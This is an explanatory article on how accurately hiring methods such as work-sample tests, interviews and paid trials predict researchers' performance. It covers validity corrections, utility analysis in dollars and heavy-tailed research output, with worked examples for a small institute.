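# Choosing researchers: work-sample tests, paid trials and other hiring methods

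## How the accuracy of a hiring method is measured

Personnel selection is the process of choosing which applicants to hire. An employer hiring a researcher can set applicants a short task taken from the job, interview them, read their past papers, ask their former supervisors about them, or pay a few of them to work for a week or two before deciding. Each method takes time and gives a partly wrong picture of the applicant. Psychologists have studied the size of these errors for more than a century, mostly in jobs other than research, and economists have added evidence from labour markets. Much of the published experience with hiring researchers comes from organisations in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Nearly all of this evidence uses the same few statistical terms, which a small example can introduce.

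Suppose an institute has three research posts and 60 applicants. Its *selection ratio*, the share of applicants it hires, is 3/60, or 5%. All 60 applicants do the same four-hour task, and a grader marks it out of 100. The average mark is 60 and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a mark from the average) is 12. Raw marks are hard to compare with other measures, so the institute converts them into *standard scores*, which count how many standard deviations a mark lies above or below the applicants' average. A mark of 72 becomes +1, and a mark of 54 becomes −0.5.

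To judge how good the task is, the institute needs a measure of job performance to compare it with. Psychologists call this measure the *criterion*, and in published studies it is most often a supervisor's rating. Suppose, unrealistically, that the institute hires all 60 people and a supervisor rates them all after a year. The *validity* of the task is the correlation between the marks and the ratings. The institute computes it by converting the ratings to standard scores too, multiplying each person's two standard scores together, and averaging the 60 products. If the people who did well on the task also do well in the job, most of the products are positive and the average moves toward 1. If marks and ratings are unrelated, the positive and negative products cancel out and the average is near 0.

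In practice, validities are far below 1. In a 1999 guide for employers, the US Department of Labor gave 0.21 to 0.35 as the typical range for a single test, rated anything above 0.35 "very beneficial", and said that validities rarely exceed 0.40.

The last term is *reliability*, which is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or a second rater makes it. If two graders mark the 60 tasks separately, the correlation between their marks is one kind of reliability. A test can be highly reliable without being useful. Two people measuring the applicants' heights would agree almost perfectly, but the heights wouldn't help predict the quality of their research.

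### Regression toward the mean

Suppose the institute predicts each applicant's standard score on the job by multiplying their standard score on the test by a number *b*. If the test's validity is *r*, the average squared error of these predictions is 1 − 2*br* + *b*², which is smallest when *b* = *r*. So the best prediction for a candidate one standard deviation above average on the test is *r* standard deviations above average on the job. Unless the test is perfect, the prediction is closer to the average than the test score was, an effect called regression toward the mean.

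In the example, a mark on the task reflects some things that carry over to the job, such as skill at designing an experiment, and some that don't, such as a good night's sleep or a task that happened to resemble last year's project. The people at the very top of a list of 60 tend to have had plenty of both skill and luck, but they bring only the skill to the job.

If the marks follow a bell curve, the top three of 60 applicants will average about two standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of 0.3, their expected job performance is only 0.6 standard deviations above the average applicant's. An employer who expected them to perform two standard deviations above average will be disappointed, and may wrongly blame the hires or their managers.

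For a single candidate, a validity of 0.3 leaves a great deal open. Take someone who scores +1. The expected performance is +0.3, but the spread around that expectation is √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95 standard deviations, hardly narrower than the spread among applicants the institute knows nothing about. There is roughly a two-in-three chance that this person's performance will land somewhere between −0.65 and +1.25. The chance of beating the average applicant is about 62%, against 50% for a coin toss. If the institute chooses this candidate over one with an average mark, it gets the better performer about 59 times in 100. And with three hires who all scored around +2, the chance that at least one of them turns out *worse* than the average applicant is about 60%. (These odds assume that performance follows a bell curve too, which research output may well not do.)

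A correlation of 0.3 means that the test accounts for 9% of the variance in performance (*r*²), not 30%. Nor does it mean that 30% of hiring decisions come out right. The test is still far from worthless, because an employer's gain from a method, averaged over many hires, rises in proportion to *r*, not *r*². The institute's three hires would have averaged +2 on the job if it had chosen with perfect foresight, and 0 if it had chosen at random. The test gives an average of 0.6, which is 30% of the possible gain.

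### Correcting for unreliable ratings and missing applicants

An institute hires only some of the 60 applicants, and supervisors make errors when they rate the people hired. Both problems lower the correlation that a study observes. The standard correction for the first dates back to Karl Pearson in 1903, and the one for the second to Charles Spearman in 1904.

Errors in the ratings are the simpler case. If a supervisor's ratings are partly noise, even a perfect test could not correlate perfectly with them. The observed correlation equals the correlation with error-free ratings multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so the correction is to divide the observed correlation by that square root. Reliability here means agreement between two supervisors. The items on one supervisor's form usually agree very well, but that is because the same opinion influences all of them.

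Researchers do not fully agree on how closely two supervisors' ratings match. The long-used figure is 0.52, from *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996). Shen (2014) reports that this figure is based on 40 samples and 14,650 people, and that other researchers have criticized it as too low. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 samples and found 0.65 overall, with 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for everyone else.

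Correcting an observed correlation of 0.25 for unreliability gives 0.35 if the reliability is 0.52, and 0.31 if it is 0.65. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* that a researcher who picks the lower reliability to be cautious therefore ends up claiming the higher validity.

The correction applies only to the ratings. Errors in the test marks also lower the test's validity, but the institute has to make its decisions using those marks, so correcting for their errors would be misleading.

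The missing applicants cause more trouble. The institute will only ever see the job performance of the people it hires. If it hired them for their high marks, those marks are bunched together, and a correlation has little to work with when everyone has nearly the same score. This bunching is *range restriction*. Let *u* be the standard deviation of marks among the people hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. If the institute hired on the marks alone, a validity of *r* among the applicants shrinks, among the people hired, to

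*r*·*u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) gives the same formula in a slightly different form. With *r* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, the numerator is 0.25 and the denominator is about 0.90, so the observed correlation falls to 0.28. The formula also converts the observed correlation back to the correlation among applicants if the observed correlation replaces *r* and 1/*u* replaces *u*.

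The formula assumes that performance rises in a straight line with test scores, with the same scatter at every score. It works fairly well on real scores. The online textbook chapter *Direct Selection* uses data on people who took both the SAT and the ACT, the main American college admission tests. The two tests correlate at 0.66 across the whole group. Among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, where *u* is 0.51, the correlation is 0.43, close to the 0.41 that the formula predicts.

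In the institute's case the restriction is severe. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues calculate in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that when the top 5% are hired on a test alone, the standard deviation of their test scores is only 0.37 times that of the applicants. A validity of 0.30 would then appear as about 0.12 among the hires. A manager who scrapped the test because its marks barely predicted who did well on the team would be discarding a method that worked.

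The two effects compound. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 against error-free ratings, and a firm hires the top-scoring half of its applicants on that test alone, which makes *u* about 0.60. Range restriction lowers the validity to 0.25, and ratings with a reliability of 0.60 lower it further to 0.20. To recover the original 0.40, a researcher has to correct for the unreliable ratings first and the range restriction second, because the reliability figure normally comes from the people hired and so already reflects the restriction.

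### Predictive and concurrent studies

The amount of range restriction depends on the study's design. In a *predictive* study, researchers test applicants and compare the scores with the later performance of those who were hired. In a *concurrent* study, they test current staff and compare the scores with ratings made at about the same time. A predictive study is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it takes a year or more, while a concurrent study can be finished in a week.

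Concurrent studies have their own weaknesses. Current employees have less reason than applicants to try hard on a test or to slant their answers. They have also had time to learn the job, and the people who failed at it may have left already. But concurrent studies suffer much less from range restriction, because the firm almost always hired its employees by some method other than the test under study. The range of their test scores is narrowed only to the extent that the old method and the new test pick out the same people. Sackett and colleagues found no two different kinds of method that correlate much above 0.50. Even at 0.50, and even if the firm hired only the top 5% by the old method, the standard deviation of employees' scores on the new test would be 0.89 times that of applicants' scores. A validity of 0.30 would then be measured as about 0.27, compared with 0.12 in the predictive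 study of the same test.

This difference overturned many accepted views. About 80% of the studies in the field's meta-analyses (analyses that pool the results of many studies) are concurrent, but the information needed to calculate *u* is normally available only for predictive studies. Researchers had applied the large corrections from those few predictive studies to all the others, which inflated the validities. Sackett and colleagues admit that they did this themselves and taught it to their students. They now recommend making no correction unless there is a sound basis for one, because they consider a small underestimate better than a large overestimate.

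Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) dispute this remedy in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, calling the resulting ranking of hiring methods "flawed and misleading". They argue that if restriction stays uncorrected, a gap between two methods may reflect a real difference or only different amounts of restriction in the underlying studies. That seems right about rankings, and it is a reason not to make much of small gaps between methods. But it does not justify the old practice of correcting a study of current staff as though it were a study of applicants.

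There is a little direct evidence on whether the two designs agree. *Does concurrent validity really estimate predictive validity in psychological testing?* (2025) examined one assessment tool among about 5,800 consumers at two large financial institutions and found no significant difference in validity between incumbents and applicants. The result applies only loosely to hiring because these people were not seeking jobs.

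### Why research is a hard case

Checking a test against job performance is conceptually straightforward "given an adequate criterion measure", according to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991). Supermarket cashiers have such a measure in the number of items they process per minute. Sackett and colleagues cite a study that recorded this speed for each cashier in four separate weeks. The correlation between any two weeks' speeds averaged about 0.80, and the four weeks combined had a reliability of 0.95, which is enough to show which cashiers are fast.

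A month in a research group shows little about how good a researcher is, because a project can run for a year or two before anyone can tell whether it worked. Its value may only become clear when other people build on it or fail to reproduce it. A rating at the end of the first year is therefore partly a guess about unfinished work. Research is also shared, so it is hard to tell from a paper with five authors who had the idea and who fixed the analysis, and the same junior researcher will look better on a strong team than on a weak one. Counting papers or citations avoids relying on the supervisor's opinion, but the counts are only available late, and it is still hard to tell who deserves the credit.

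One way to measure job performance is to watch people do the job. The US Army tried this in the 1980s in a programme called Project A, in which soldiers did set tasks, such as repairing a broken radio, while a trained observer ticked off each correct step. This method requires someone to know the correct steps in advance, so it is poorly suited to research, where finding the steps is most of the job.

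Evidence from jobs of all kinds supports this, though the figure for researchers could be different. Sackett and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which agreement between supervisors was 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. Ratings also depend on who gives them. Across 115 samples and 37,752 people, *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings.

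Dividing a hiring method's measured validity by the square root of the ratings' reliability corrects for low agreement between supervisors. It does not correct for mistakes they share, which are a worse problem. Two supervisors might both think highly of a researcher who writes clearly and finishes what she starts, and both fail to notice that she picks questions whose answers change nothing. A validity of 0.4 against supervisors' ratings therefore measures how well a method predicts their approval, and its validity for predicting good research could be higher or lower.

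Research employers also tend to be small, so it is hard for them to measure a hiring method's accuracy from their own records. A study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 at the usual 5% significance level. An institute that hires three researchers a year would need about 28 years to collect that many, and far longer once range restriction had shrunk the correlation.

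## How much a more accurate hiring decision is worth

A small institute may never collect enough data to measure the validity of its own tests, but it still has to decide how much time to spend choosing people. Psychologists use *utility analysis* to calculate what a selection method is worth. The earliest version used a test's validity to estimate the share of hires who would do well in the job. Later versions put a money value on the improvement in hiring.

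### The share of hires who succeed

In the 1930s psychologists often judged a test by an "efficiency" index equal to 1 − √(1 − *r*²), which measures how much the test narrows the error in predicting one person's performance. On this index a validity of 0.5 is only 13% as good as a perfect test, and a validity of 0.2 only 2% as good. Taylor and Russell argued in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests* (1939) that these figures had made people needlessly pessimistic about tests. An employer needs the group it hires to contain more good people than it would have without the test, which doesn't require a precise forecast for each applicant.

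Their method can be shown on a chart with a dot for each applicant, where the test score runs from left to right and later job performance from bottom to top. A vertical line marks the lowest score that gets someone hired, and a horizontal line marks the lowest performance that the employer considers satisfactory. The dots to the right of the vertical line are the hires, and the success rate is the share of those dots that are also above the horizontal line. If both measures follow a bell curve, the success rate depends only on the validity, the selection ratio and the *base rate*, which is the share of people who would be satisfactory if the employer hired without the test.

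Suppose half of all applicants would be satisfactory and the test has a validity of 0.5. If the employer hires the top 30%, 74% of its hires will be satisfactory. If it hires only the top 10%, 84% will be. Being more selective can make up for a mediocre test. An employer who uses this test to hire the top 20% gets a slightly higher share of satisfactory hires than one who uses a perfect test but has to hire 65% of the same pool.

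The institute with three posts and 60 applicants hires 5%. For that selection ratio, Taylor and Russell's tables give these success rates:

| Base rate | Validity 0.10 | Validity 0.20 | Validity 0.30 | Validity 0.40 | Validity 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58% | 67% | 74% | 82% | 88% |
| 20% | 26% | 33% | 41% | 49% | 59% |
| 10% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 31% | 39% |
| 5% | 7% | 11% | 14% | 19% | 24% |

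How much a test helps depends heavily on the base rate, the share of applicants who would be good enough. If the institute only wants people who are better than the average applicant, a test with a validity of 0.3 will lead it to hire the right person about three times in four. If it wants researchers as good as the best tenth of applicants, the same test raises its success rate from 10% to 25%, which is a large improvement but still leaves three out of four hires below that standard.

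The weakness of the tables is that they count each hire as either a success or a failure. A researcher who barely meets the standard counts the same as one who founds a new line of work, and someone has to set that standard.

### From standard scores to money

Brogden removed the pass mark in 1949 by giving performance a money value, and Cronbach and Gleser added the cost of testing in 1965. The formula follows almost directly from regression toward the mean. In standard scores, if the hires have a mean test score of *z̄*, their mean performance will be *r* × *z̄*. Multiplying this by SDy, the money value of one standard deviation of job performance in one year, gives the gain per hire per year. The employer then multiplies by the number of hires and the years they stay, and subtracts the cost of testing everyone who applied:

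gain = hires × years × *r* × SDy × *z̄* − applicants × cost per applicant

Cabrera and Raju (2001) point out in *Utility Analysis* that the formula is correct only if the test predicts supervisors' ratings and the money value of people's work equally well. Researchers measure *r* against the ratings because they hardly ever know the money value.

Suppose the institute hires three of 60 applicants and pays each $150,000 a year. Suppose also that SDy, the standard deviation of the yearly dollar value of a researcher's work, is 40% of salary, or $60,000. The top 5% of a bell curve has a mean standard score of 2.06, though the top three of only 60 people will average about 2.0. Using 2.06, each 0.1 of validity is worth 0.1 × $60,000 × 2.06, or about $12,000 per hire per year. A test with a validity of 0.3 is worth about $37,000 per hire per year compared with choosing at random, or about $111,000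 a year for all three hires.

Most employers would get less, because they are less selective. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) reports that employers typically hire 30% to 70% of applicants. If an employer hires half its applicants, the mean standard score of those hired is only 0.8, so at the same salary an extra 0.1 of validity is worth about $4,800.

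Most of the cost is people's time. A salary of $150,000 over 2,000 working hours is $75 an hour, and overheads might double that to $150. At the higher rate, having a researcher spend one hour marking each of the 60 four-hour tasks costs $9,000. The candidates' 240 hours, at $75 an hour, add $18,000. To recover the $27,000 within a year, the test has to raise the validity of the hiring process by about 0.07. If the hires stay for three years, an increase of 0.024 is enough.

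If the institute doesn't pay the candidates, its only cost is the $9,000, and it needs a validity gain of just 0.024 to break even in the first year. Employers who don't pay candidates therefore have a reason to set longer tasks than they would if they had to pay for all the time involved. The 57 people who don't get a job work most of the unpaid hours.

Finding more applicants also raises the mean score of those hired, but in this example improving the test is worth more. If the institute doubled its pool to 120 equally good applicants, the mean score of the top three would rise from about 2.06 to 2.34. With a validity of 0.3, that increase is worth about $5,000 per hire per year, or $15,000 a year for all three, and testing the extra 60 people would cost $27,000. Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.4 would be worth more than twice as much as doubling the pool.

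### Estimating the value of good performance

An employer can look up its number of hires and selection ratio, and take a validity from published studies, but SDy is much harder to find. Cabrera and Raju say that this problem made the formula impractical for more than 25 years.

In 1979, Schmidt, Hunter and two colleagues proposed getting round this problem by asking supervisors. In their study of computer programmers, each supervisor estimated the yearly value of the work of an average programmer, of one better than 85% of colleagues, and of one better than only 15%. The researchers suggested that supervisors consider what an outside firm would charge for the same work. On a bell curve, the 85th and 15th percentiles each lie about one standard deviation from the middle, so SDy can be estimated by averaging the differences in value between the average programmer and each of the other two.

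Supervisors often give very different answers to these questions. Their answers vary less in a modified version, where they first estimate the value of an average worker and then hear the group's average answer before estimating the other two. Another method divides the salary among the job's main tasks by importance, multiplies each share by the employee's rating on that task, and adds the results. The simplest method is a rule of thumb that Hunter and Schmidt proposed in 1982. Most of the estimates they reviewed lay between 40% and 70% of average salary, so they suggested 40% as a cautious figure and 70% as a generous one. By 1998 Schmidt and Hunter were calling 40% a lower bound, with true values usually "considerably higher".

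The evidence for the 40% rule was thin. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a chapter by a National Research Council committee that reviewed employment testing in the United States, traces one important use of the figure to eight studies. Six of them covered clerks, nursing aides, machine operators and similar workers, and found standard deviations of 10% to 25% of wages. The other two used supervisors' estimates and gave 55% and 60% for computer programmers and budget analysts. The 40% figure lies between these results and fits neither group of jobs. The committee preferred 20% for the mostly routine jobs it was considering.

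The gap between the two groups fits what Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) found when they compared jobs directly. In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, they collected data on employees' output and adjusted the data for measurement error and range restriction. The standard deviation of output was about 19% of average output in low-complexity jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in high-complexity jobs. It was even larger in sales jobs. In a high-complexity job, someone one standard deviation above average therefore produces nearly 50% more than an average colleague.

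Cabrera and Raju attribute the pattern to how much freedom people have in their work. On an assembly line the process sets the pace, so a very able worker can't do much more than anyone else. The leader of an advertising team decides how to do the job, so ability and effort show up in the results. In one of their examples, an employer hires the top 40% of applicants. A method with a validity of 0.25 is worth $7,243 per hire where SDy is $30,000, while one with a validity of 0.65 is worth $3,139 where SDy is $5,000.

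Researchers have a lot of freedom, so 40% of salary is probably not too high for them, though this is an inference from other complex jobs. Research output is also hard to count, and if it is as unequal across researchers as some data suggest, a single standard deviation describes it poorly.

Cabrera and Raju report that nobody had established how accurate SDy estimates are, so critics have some reason to call them guesswork. But an employer can avoid much of the problem by calculating how low SDy would have to be before a test stopped paying for itself. If the institute's $27,000 test raises validity by 0.1, it breaks even in the first year at an SDy of about $44,000, or 29% of salary. If the hires stay for three years, SDy only has to exceed 10% of salary, the bottom of the range found for routine jobs. So the decision to use the test can be sound even when the estimate of its value is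 off by a factor of two or three.

Employers can also estimate the gain without estimating SDy. Some supervisors were unwilling or unable to distinguish between an average employee and one at the 85th percentile, because they saw employees as either meeting the requirements or not. Raju, Cabrera and a colleague therefore proposed asking only for the value of an average successful employee and that of an average unsuccessful one. The gain per hire is the difference between the two values, multiplied by the increase in the success rate.

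Suppose the institute counts a hire as successful if they perform as well as the best fifth of applicants. Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.4 then raises the success rate from 41% to 49%. With an SDy of $60,000, the best fifth produce on average $105,000 a year more than everyone else, so the 8-percentage-point increase is worth about $8,400 per hire per year. This is lower than the $12,000 from the other formula because it leaves out differences in performance within the successful and unsuccessful groups.

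### Declined offers and the comparison with random hiring

The calculation so far assumes that the three highest scorers all accept the job. Murphy (1986), in *When Your Top Choice Turns You Down*, observed that when some candidates decline, the employer goes further down its list, so the people it hires are nearly always less able on average than those who got the first offers.

The loss from declined offers depends on who declines. If half the applicants would turn the job down, regardless of their scores, the institute is in effect choosing three people from 30. The mean score of its hires falls from about 2.0 to 1.7, and 0.1 of validity is worth $10,000 instead of $12,000. The loss is larger if the best candidates have better offers elsewhere. If the top three all decline and the next three accept, the mean score is about 1.4 and the value drops to roughly $8,600. This is more likely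 when the institute and its rivals all use accurate tests, because they will make offers to the same few people. Some of the money an institute might spend on identifying its favourite candidates would then be better spent on their salaries, or on staff time to reply to them quickly.

A more serious problem is the comparison with random hiring. Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Validity and Utility of Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, admit in a footnote that employers rarely if ever choose at random. They defend it as the baseline that best shows how large the differences between methods could be. But an employer who already reads CVs and holds interviews wants to know what a new test would *add*. The formula can answer that if *r* is replaced by the difference in validity between the new process and the old. An institute whose interviews already give it a validity of 0.2, and whose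 whole process reaches 0.3 once it adds a test, should credit the test with 0.1. (Two methods with validities of 0.2 and 0.3 don't make a process with a validity of 0.5, because validities don't simply add up.)

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as a well-known claim from the 1980s shows. In a report for the US Department of Labor, John Hunter estimated that the federal Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, could raise productivity by almost $80 billion if it chose people by their scores on its ability test. He assumed a validity of 0.5, an SDy of 40% of wages and the selection of one applicant in ten, which gives a mean score of 1.76. Their product is a gain of 35% of wages. The service placed 4 million people in 1980, at an average wage of $16,000, and the average worker stayed 3.6 years, so total wages were about $230 billion.

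The National Research Council committee changed nearly every number in the calculation. It put the gain in validity at 0.2, because it didn't accept the statistical corrections behind the figure of 0.5 and thought existing selection methods were probably worth something. It halved SDy to 20%. It also used a less extreme selection ratio, with a mean score of 1.40, since the service was placing about one applicant in six. These changes cut the gain from 35% to 5.6%, or $13 billion, and allowing for the lower value of later benefits reduced it to about $10.75 billion. If nine in ten applicants would find work one way or another, the gain was only $1.5 billion.

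The committee also noticed that Hunter made inconsistent assumptions about how employers had been hiring. His validity of 0.5 included a correction for range restriction, which is only needed if employers have been choosing people in a way related to their test scores, but his comparison with random hiring assumed they hadn't.

Better selection may still be worth something to an individual employer, as the committee said. But it rejected the dollar estimates, including its own, as a guide to policy because they look more precise than the evidence allows. The institute's $12,000 has the same problem. If SDy were 20% of salary and the mean score 1.4, each 0.1 of validity would be worth $4,200.

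### How managers respond to the figures

In *The Futility of Utility Analysis* (1994), Latham and Whyte tested whether money figures would persuade 143 experienced managers to adopt a valid selection procedure, as psychologists had hoped. Managers who saw a utility analysis, which estimates the procedure's value in money, were less willing to adopt it, even though the analysis showed a substantial net benefit. According to Cabrera and Raju, the managers responded better to information about validity, with or without a table showing how likely people with different scores were to succeed.

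The managers may not have understood the analysis, so Whyte and Latham ran another experiment, reported in *The Futility of Utility Analysis Revisited* (1997). An expert explained the method to some of the managers and answered their questions, but support fell again. The expert, Steven Cronshaw, later suggested that his explanation might have come across as a sales pitch. The experiment had only 41 managers across three conditions, too few to support a firm conclusion.

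Two researchers who used exactly the same materials as Latham and Whyte could not reproduce the drop in support, and neither could Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, in two studies with 145 and 186 participants. When they rewrote the information to make it easier to follow, it had a small to moderate positive effect. In a later experiment, *Utility analysis: do estimates and format matter?*, 185 managers read about a hypothetical test with benefits of different sizes, and were largely indifferent to the size of the dollar figure.

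Money figures probably don't put managers off, but they don't do much to persuade them either. The managers' indifference is easier to defend than the psychologists' early disappointment suggests, because a manager who is shown an enormous estimated benefit and can't check the SDy behind it has good reason to give it little weight.

### When the benefits fall outside the employer

A salary is a reasonable starting point for valuing someone's work if the employer sells what the person produces, but it is a worse one for research. Suppose a researcher at the institute develops and publishes a better way to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Any company can use the method for free, and the institute earns nothing from it. The researcher's salary depends on the institute's donors and on what the researcher could earn elsewhere, and neither need closely reflect the method's value to everyone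 who uses it.

The usual ways of estimating SDy don't fix this. The 40% rule and the method that divides up the salary both start from pay, and asking what an outside firm would charge gives the cost of producing the work, not its benefit.

Suppose an average researcher's yearly work is worth $450,000 to the world, three times the salary, and the standard deviation (SDy) is 48% of that, as in other complex jobs, or $216,000. Each 0.1 of validity is then worth about $45,000 per hire per year instead of $12,000. Nobody knows whether three is the right multiple, and for much research it could well be less than one.

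A higher value of research also makes hiring more expensive. If a researcher's work is worth three times their salary, an hour they spend marking a test is worth three times what they are paid for it, and the same may be true of the four hours a candidate spends taking it. The $27,000 test would then cost $81,000. Because benefits and costs rise roughly together, the case for longer tests becomes only slightly stronger. There is a stronger case for spending cash, for instance to pay someone outside research to organise the applications.

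An institute that cares about a whole field also has to consider where its hires would otherwise have gone. The committee wrote of the national economy that "One firm's gain is another firm's loss." If a neighbouring group would have hired the same excellent researcher, the field gains only the extra good she does at the institute. Better selection can still help by putting the most able people in the jobs where ability matters most. The committee's preferred figures implied that if every employer in the country did this as well as possible, national output would rise by around 1%, far below the 35% that Hunter had calculated for employers using the Employment Service. A small field may have more to gain, particularly if its best applicants tend to leave for other work when turned down.

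## Finding the best researchers when output is very unequal

The money formula uses one number, the standard deviation, to describe how much people differ. This works well if performance follows a bell curve, where most people are close to the average and hardly anyone produces several times as much as a typical colleague. Research output appears to be far more unequal. Its distribution is probably *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. If so, the institute with 60 applicants has a lot to gain from hiring the best one or two, provided it can tell who they are.

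### Counting papers, awards and goals

For decades psychologists assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and some made their data fit that assumption. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) describes how researchers had supervisors fit their ratings to a bell curve and advised dropping an employee with extraordinary sales from the data.

O'Boyle and Aguinis therefore counted results instead of using supervisors' ratings. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. For the researchers, they took the five leading journals in each of 54 fields and counted how many papers each author published there between January 2000 and June 2009. Every coauthor got full credit for a paper. For the other groups, they used measures such as award nominations, election wins and points scored. They then checked whether a bell curve or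 a Pareto curve, on which very large values are much more common, fit each sample better. The Pareto curve fit better in 186 samples, including all 54 research fields.

In agriculture, for example, 460 of the 25,006 researchers had ten or more papers, whereas a bell curve predicts about 35. Across all the fields, the top 5% of researchers produced 26% of the papers and the top 1% produced 10%. The median researcher had one paper. A researcher at the 84th percentile, which is one standard deviation above the mean on a bell curve, had three. Researchers at the percentiles for two and three standard deviations above the mean had eight and 26.

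It was easy for the Pareto curve to fit better than the symmetrical one. The data included only researchers with at least one paper, and about two-thirds of them had exactly one, so a symmetrical curve was bound to fit badly. The Pareto curve also fitted badly by the usual standards of the test, though much less badly.

Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) ran a stricter test in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, comparing how well seven distributions fitted 229 samples. A pure power law, which O'Boyle and Aguinis had argued for, fitted best in only five. In 75% of the samples, the best fit was one of two distributions with an exponential tail, which are very unequal but have fewer extreme values at the top. The bell curve fitted best in 11 samples, including several groups of bank tellers. Of the 54 research fields, 34 best fitted a power law with an exponential cutoff, which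 makes extreme values at the top rarer, nine fitted a lognormal curve and three a pure power law. The difference matters because a pure power law can be extremely unequal. In one example in the paper, the top 10% of people produce 99.5% of the output.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) objected to how output was counted. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, they listed seven conditions a measure must meet to show how performance is distributed. It must reflect people's behaviour, combine many behaviours, include the full range of performers and of performance, cover a fixed period, compare similar jobs, and be free of distortion by people's motives. Using data from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, they showed that measures can look highly skewed when they fail these conditions, and fit a bell curve better when they meet them more closely. They concluded that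 large departures from the bell curve often result from how performance is measured.

Counting papers breaks several of the rules. It leaves out everyone who published nothing in the chosen journals, and it compares a doctoral student who left after one paper with a laboratory head whose name goes on everything the laboratory publishes. Leaving people out can itself create skew. The blog post *Normal density is not fractal* (2012) points out that if ability follows a bell curve and only the ablest people get to compete, the competitors' performance won't follow one. Another critic objects in *If you redefine performance magical things happen* (2015) that O'Boyle and Aguinis apply results from professional athletes to average workers.

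Beck and colleagues' argument about comparable jobs is sound. Knowing that a laboratory head has 26 papers does little to predict how much two applicants for the same junior post will differ. But requiring a measure to reflect behaviour nearly settles the dispute by definition. Two researchers may work equally hard and carefully while one produces results worth ten times as much, and a funder who wants results has good reason to care about that difference.

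Supervisors' ratings can't settle how performance is distributed. In *Evaluating Indicators of Job Performance* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, managers' ratings fitted a bell curve, while objective measures fitted an exponential one. The ratings might be right, or they might just be noisy. In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, Marritt simulates a firm that hires the top fifth of its applicants and removes its worst-rated staff every year. After five years the staff's true ability no longer follows a bell curve, but adding a realistic amount of rating error makes their ratings look close to one.

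### Inequality that nobody could have predicted

Even if output is very unequal, an employer can use only the part of the inequality that is visible before hiring. If 60 equally able researchers each had the same small chance every year of making a major discovery, then after a decade a few would have made two or three and most would have made none. No hiring method could have picked out those few in advance, because they were no more able than the rest. *Star Performers in Twenty-First Century Organizations* (Aguinis and O'Boyle, 2014) defines stars by their output rather than their traits, so an employer can recognise one only after the fact.

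Joo and colleagues link each shape to a process that could produce it. They associate a pure power law with sudden, unpredictable jumps in output, and a lognormal curve with feedback, as when a successful paper brings a grant that pays for the next two. They associate exponential tails with a simpler process in which some people steadily add output faster than others. This last process is the most helpful to an employer, because a faster rate can show up early. Joo and colleagues infer that the rate at which someone has been accumulating output, not their starting level, predicts their future output. They inferred this from the shapes of the curves, so it is a hypothesis that still needs to be tested by following individual people.

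### What a high score predicts

A lognormal model lets us calculate how much unequal output changes the value of a test. Output is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens when advantages multiply, so someone who is somewhat better at choosing questions, running experiments and writing up results ends up far ahead overall.

Suppose researchers' output is lognormal, and let *s* be the standard deviation of log output. If *s* = 1, a researcher one standard deviation higher produces about 2.7 times as much. The top 5% then produce 26% of the total and the top 1% produce 9%, nearly the same as the 26% and 10% in O'Boyle and Aguinis's data. A lognormal with *s* = 1 therefore describes their researchers reasonably well, whatever the exact shape of the tail.

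Now let *r* be the correlation between the test score and *log* output, and set the average log output to 0. For candidates with a standard score of *z*, log output has a mean of *srz* and a variance of *s*²(1 − *r*²). The average of a lognormal quantity is the exponential of its log mean plus half its log variance, so these candidates have an expected output of

exp(*srz* + *s*²(1 − *r*²)/2)

The average over all applicants is exp(*s*²/2). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the expected output of a candidate as a multiple of the average applicant's:

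exp(*srz* − *s*²*r*²/2)

For a candidate with a standard score of 2.06, the mean of the top 5%, the formula gives these multiples:

| *s* | Share of output from the top 5% | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 26% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 1.5 | 44% | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

If output followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 48% of the average, the figure for complex jobs, the same candidate would be expected to produce 1.4 times the average at *r* = 0.4. With *s* = 1 the multiple is 2.1, so the candidate's advantage over an average applicant is more than twice as large.

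In the model, only part of the eventual inequality in output can be predicted when hiring. With *s* = 1, the people who turn out to be the top 5% produce 5.2 times the average. If *r* is 0.4, the people with the top 5% of test scores produce only 2.1 times the average. An employer who sees the first figure in a study of star researchers and expects it from a good test will greatly overestimate what the test can achieve.

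The multiple of 2.1 is an average, and a typical hire will produce less. About 36% of candidates with this score will produce less than the average applicant would have. Roughly 8% will produce more than five times the average, compared with under 2% of all applicants, and these few people account for much of the benefit. An institute that hires three researchers may easily get nobody this productive, which will make its test look worse than it is.

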